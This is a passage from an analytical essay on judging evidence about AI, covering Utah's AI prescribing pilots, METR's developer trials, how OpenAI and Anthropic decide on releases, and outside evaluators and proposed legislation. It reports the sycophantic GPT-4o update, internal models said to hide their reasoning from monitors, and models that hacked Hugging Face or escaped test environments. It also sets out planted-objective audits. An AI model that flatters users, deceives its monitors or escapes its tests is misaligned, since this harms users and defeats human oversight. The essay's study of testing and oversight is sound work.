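To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The first stage should catch gross errors before they hurt anyone, but it can't rule out rare ones. By the rule used earlier for Houston's firearms examiners, 100 patients without a serious event are consistent with a true rate as high as 3%, and 500 with a rate as high as 0.6%. The agreement target is also imprecise. If the first stage counts one verdict per patient, an AI that agrees with physicians 90% of the time in the long run would still reach 95 out of 100 about one time in seventeen, and one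 that agrees 95% of the time would fall short almost four times in ten.

The monthly sample is even weaker. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a month and gives five of them an unsuitable prescription that causes no reported side effect. A sample of 100 patients would miss all five errors about 60% of the time.

None of the stages can show whether the AI or a doctor prescribes better. Measuring agreement assumes the physician is correct, so the AI would be marked wrong whenever it was right and the physician was not. Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026, shows how much the score can depend on the physician's verdict. Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, and the figure rose to 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. The second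 review therefore resolved about two-thirds of the disagreements in the AI's favor. An acne AI with the same record would miss the 95% target on the first figure and meet it on the second.

Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, and the company reports to the state each month, but patients' progress can't settle the question either. People tend to seek treatment when their skin is at its worst, so many would improve anyway, much as Connecticut's traffic deaths were likely to fall after a record year. A randomized trial would send half of applicants to a physician through the same app and have dermatologists rate everyone's skin without knowing who had prescribed. If 50% of one group improved and 60% of the other, the trial would need about 775 patients to detect the difference reliably, not many more than the first two stages will enroll.

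Utah's officials have a reasonable case for checking safety before benefits. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* for the renewal pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that it lacks robust evidence of benefits because it put safety first and scheduled most outcome measures for later. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. For someone who would otherwise wait months or go without care, an AI slightly worse than a dermatologist could still be a gain. Utah could test this by choosing at random who gets access first. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the state has brought outside evaluators into its new medical pilots, and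 they could propose such a test.

In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter urging suspension of the renewal pilot. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reports that 11 of the board's 14 members signed it. Suspension would have protected patients from any harm the AI was causing, but it would also have kept the state from finding out whether the AI was causing harm.

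### Developers who would not work without AI

Many software developers trust AI so much that they won't give it up for a test. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. They worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer.

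The developers had to guess what would have happened otherwise, as did the New York lawyers who credited a settlement meeting with ending their appeals. A company that asks its staff whether a new tool helps is collecting the same kind of guess.

The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. In March of that year, METR estimated that the longest software tasks the best models could complete half the time took skilled humans about an hour. In November 2026, it reported up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks.

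METR started a second trial of how AI affects developers' speed in August 2025, and in February 2026 it reported that the design no longer worked. Some developers declined to take part, even though they would be paid, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Lower pay than in the first trial probably also put people off. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but chance could explain either figure. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger.

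Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If she submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, because she doesn't want to risk having to do the others without it, the trial will find no benefit.

These developers refused because they were sure of the answer, like some of the reconstruction surgeons. They weren't protecting themselves, since nobody was going to judge them by the result. Their confidence was mistaken in early 2025 and much better grounded a year later, but it probably felt the same to them both times.

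An organization has only a limited time to test a popular tool against unaided work. While the tool is new, the organization can randomly choose which teams get it first, as Campbell and others recommended for any program that arrives in stages. Once people refuse to work without the tool, researchers can still compare versions of it, but they may no longer be able to recruit a group that works without it. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in breast screening, though they had a trial under way before it became routine.

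## AI developers' decisions to release a model

Hospitals and companies can test only the AI tools that developers choose to release. Before releasing a model, developers run many tests on it, some of them randomized. They have published much less about how well their own staff judge the results.

### How a release happens

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explained its procedure in 2025 after a launch went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version of a model went through four kinds of check:

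1. Staff ran it on standard sets of questions covering subjects such as math and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness.
2. Experienced model designers spent time talking to it, which they informally called "vibe checks."
3. Safety staff measured how it responded to people with harmful aims and to questions about subjects such as suicide. For the most capable models, they also assessed whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and testers inside and outside the company tried to break its safeguards.
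4. A small number of users tried it in an *A/B test*, which compares people who get a new version with people who keep the old one.

OpenAI weighed the test results and decided whether to release the model. A bad result on the main safety tests could block a release, but OpenAI used its measures of deception mostly to track progress.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also writes a formal argument, in which its staff explain why they think a model's dangers are low, and publishes it as a risk report. Its staff also decide whether a model has crossed a *threshold*, a level of ability set in advance as a signal for more caution. Part of the evidence comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff about how much the model helps them. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team has reviewed at least one of the risk reports, and METR, the organization that ran the trials with software developers,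 read a draft of that review.

Nearly all of this work tests the model. Judgment starts when people have to weigh the results against one another. Suppose thirty tests look good, one looks bad and two experienced testers are uneasy. Another test would give the managers one more result, but it can't show whether they usually make the right decision from such evidence.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

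On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's staff could see the problem by Sunday, April 27, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

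Most of the checks had looked good, and users in the A/B test had liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery, which none of the launch tests measured. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' ratings despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call."

The A/B test was probably right that users liked the new version. But people tend to like flattery, so their ratings combined two things:

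$$\text{measured gain} = \text{real gain} + \text{liking for flattery}$$

Suppose the update made the answers two points worse for users on some scale, while flattery added five points to their ratings. The test would have shown a three-point gain. Adding users would have narrowed the margin of error around that figure, making OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI's A/B tests were also partly circular because they measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the new version partly on the same kind of rating. The company's first explanation, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A better trial would have followed users for longer and had independent graders score the conversations for flattery. That would have taken more time and required someone to identify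 flattery as a possible problem beforehand.

OpenAI concluded that it should give more weight to its testers' impressions, and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. That may be wise, but one case is little evidence for it. We would also need to know how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad and testers always object to the bad ones. If they also object to 60% of the good ones, an update they object to has only a 16% chance of being bad. If they object to 10% of the good ones, the chance is 53%. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, far too few to tell these two rates apart.

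Under the new rule, if testers' doubts stop a launch, nobody will find out whether the doubts were justified. OpenAI also plans an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback. If OpenAI gave these volunteers some of the models that worried its testers, it could check whether the testers' doubts were usually justified.

### Testing until the model passes

A developer can also make a test less informative by using it too often. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this problem on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, after reading the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's public report on the model's safety testing. Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. The writer suspected that the company had continued until a snapshot did well on enough of the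 tests, then released it.

Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developer tests twenty snapshots of the model, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. This is close to a worst case, because snapshots of one model are similar, so their results aren't independent. A pass may also be real, because training fixed the flaw. The developer could check whether it is by setting aside a few tests and never using them to guide training.

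### Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's staff survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

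Anthropic's answer was probably right, but its argument was weak. Someone who scored only the answer would give Anthropic full marks. But if 95% of models are safe, a committee that always answers "safe" will be right 95% of the time without reading anything.

METR also had reasons to doubt what staff say about their own productivity. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, published the same month, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, and METR suspects they did so because they remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

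In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to the commentator Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

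METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the two sides were. If Anthropic's staff had put the chance that the models had crossed the threshold at 40% and METR's staff had put it at 55%, they would have given opposite verdicts.

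Analysts also have a lot of freedom in how they produce such figures. A METR team spent 11 weeks studying how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team's main estimate was about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Anthropic's August report estimated a different quantity, how much AI speeds up research, but that is probably no easier to estimate.

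### Why a lack of tests proves little here

All six explanations predict that AI developers will avoid randomized evaluation of their release decisions.

Each company releases only a few major models a year. If one release in fifty led to a disaster and a better procedure cut that to one in a hundred, a trial would need more than 4,600 releases to detect the improvement. At six a year, that would take over 750 years.

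Developers also have little evidence about whether their release decisions were right. The worst outcomes are rare and may come late, so a year without one after a release proves little. If each release carried a 5% risk of disaster, a company would still have about a 60% chance of making ten releases without a disaster. When a company withholds a model, nobody learns what would have happened if it had been released.

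The moral objection to randomizing is unusually strong for model releases. Nobody could defend releasing a model at random when it might help someone build a biological weapon. The people who decide also have money and reputations at stake. Risk reports and system cards reassure the public and governments, but a record of wrong decisions would not. The staff who could run a randomized evaluation are busy with the next model.

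We therefore can't tell from the absence of such tests which explanation is correct. We could learn more by offering companies a test that avoids most of these problems. For example, a second panel could read the evidence on a model and reach its own verdict, with no power over the release. This test would need no ground truth, put no users at risk and, if the panel came from inside the company, reveal no secrets to outsiders. If a company refused it even with the results kept private, few explanations would remain besides self-protection and lack of time.

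### How developers could test their own judgment

METR's reviews resemble the duplicate panels that NeurIPS used for papers, since two groups read much of the same evidence. But METR's staff saw Anthropic's conclusion before they reached their own, and most of the evidence came from Anthropic. In a true duplicate test, both panels would get the raw results before anyone had written an argument about them. Each would estimate the probability that the model had crossed each threshold. A model may have separate thresholds for biology, hacking and automated research, so even six releases a year would produce eighteen comparisons. If the panels gave opposite verdicts on six of the eighteen, their average error rate would be at least one in six, because at least one panel must be wrong each time they disagree.

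The company could also score staff forecasts. Before each update, testers and managers would privately write down the chance that the company would withdraw it within a month. If a tester said 30%, a manager said 5%, and the company withdrew the update, their Brier scores would be 0.49 and 0.90, where lower is better. A single event wouldn't show who had better judgment, and the company couldn't score forecasts for updates it never released.

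Forecasts of test results avoid both problems. Developers constantly run tests whose results arrive within days whether or not they release the model. Before each test, staff could predict, for example, whether testers will get past the model's safeguards in more than 2% of attempts. After a few hundred such questions, the company would know who predicts test results well, though those people may still be poor at predicting how the public will use a model.

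In 2025, Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model and had teams audit the model. Because the organizers knew about the objective, they could check whether each team found it.

Auditors who know that a model has a planted flaw will keep looking until they find something, so a company that wants to measure their accuracy should also give them normal models. Suppose a team examines ten models, five of which have a planted flaw, and has to say which ones. Tossing a coin for each model would give at least eight right answers about one time in eighteen, so eight would be only fair evidence of skill, and nine would be quite strong evidence. The company could also randomly give some teams full access to the model and others only the access a customer has. Comparing their results would show how much access matters, which companies and outside evaluators now argue about.

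Organizers can plant only the flaws they can imagine, and a flaw that training produces by accident may be harder to find. Training altered models also takes time and money. Planting errors in the evidence instead would be much cheaper. METR noticed that Anthropic had miscounted a missing survey answer. A company could insert similar mistakes into old evidence files, give the files to its release committee, and count how many mistakes the committee noticed.

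### Doubts inside the companies

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

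The article doesn't say how many employees share these doubts, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Private forecasts from all technical staff would show how common and how strong the doubts are, and would leave a record. The GPT-4o testers could say only that something felt wrong, which managers could easily set aside in favor of the users' ratings.

The same sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, the test results a release panel reads are less reliable than they look, and two careful panels could agree on a wrong answer. This is a reason to prefer seeded tests to duplicate panels, because seeded tests measure whether reviewers can detect the deception.

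An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both replies may be sincere, but they are promises about future decisions, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies were keeping them.

### Outside evaluators

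In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that legislation should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies, and should limit the speed of AI development. He opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He also argues that a leading company has the most influence over how its rivals behave, which is a reason not to fall behind. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

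In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from what they publish.

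Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that it can't publish all its evidence, because some would help criminals and some would help competitors. It argues that outsiders who see the evidence can instead publish conclusions the public can trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason for anyone worried about the pace of AI, but the removal also means that no third party can check METR's reading. METR itself found much of the removed evidence open to several interpretations.

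Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gives another argument for embedded evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators have often tested only the finished model shortly before release. But a model can cause harm while its developer is still using it internally, as when unreleased models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound. Including decisions about internal use would also give a company more decisions it could score, since developers decide to start using a model internally before they decide whether to release it.

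SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR, and METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties would often have to step aside. These are fair criticisms of METR's power, but they count less against its judgment, since METR published disagreements with Anthropic in May and November.

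### Whether anyone would score the evaluators

Most current proposals would add evaluators or give them more power. The White House has a nonbinding accord with the leading developers, and on December 3, 2026, the government's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for carrying it out (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

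Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors. In a September letter, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate to require independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

Members of Congress have put forward three bills that would go further, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare:

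| Bill | Who would test the models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Government could block a dangerous model |

Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, defended it by saying that "no industry gets to police itself" (press release, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs: *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors argue that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, wants "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

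None of these proposals, as supporters and reporters describe them, would measure how often evaluators are right. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, came closest when she said in the EconoTimes article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. But an evaluator with poor judgment could still misinterpret the results of a repeatable test.

Government evaluators would face the same incentives as a judge deciding bail, since only their mistakes of leniency would come to light. Evaluators hired by the companies would face pressure to be lenient.

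A regulator could check for both kinds of bias. The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts rely on outside verification organizations, so the regulator could occasionally send the same model to two of them without telling either. If developers could choose their verifier, a lenient one might attract the most business, and these duplicate assignments would reveal its leniency. The regulator could also send each organization some models with planted flaws and some without, much as Houston's crime laboratory tests its analysts with fake evidence.

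Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues call this delay the act's biggest problem. If Congress keeps the delay, the government could at least use the time to run seeded tests on its evaluators before they start advising it on which models to block.
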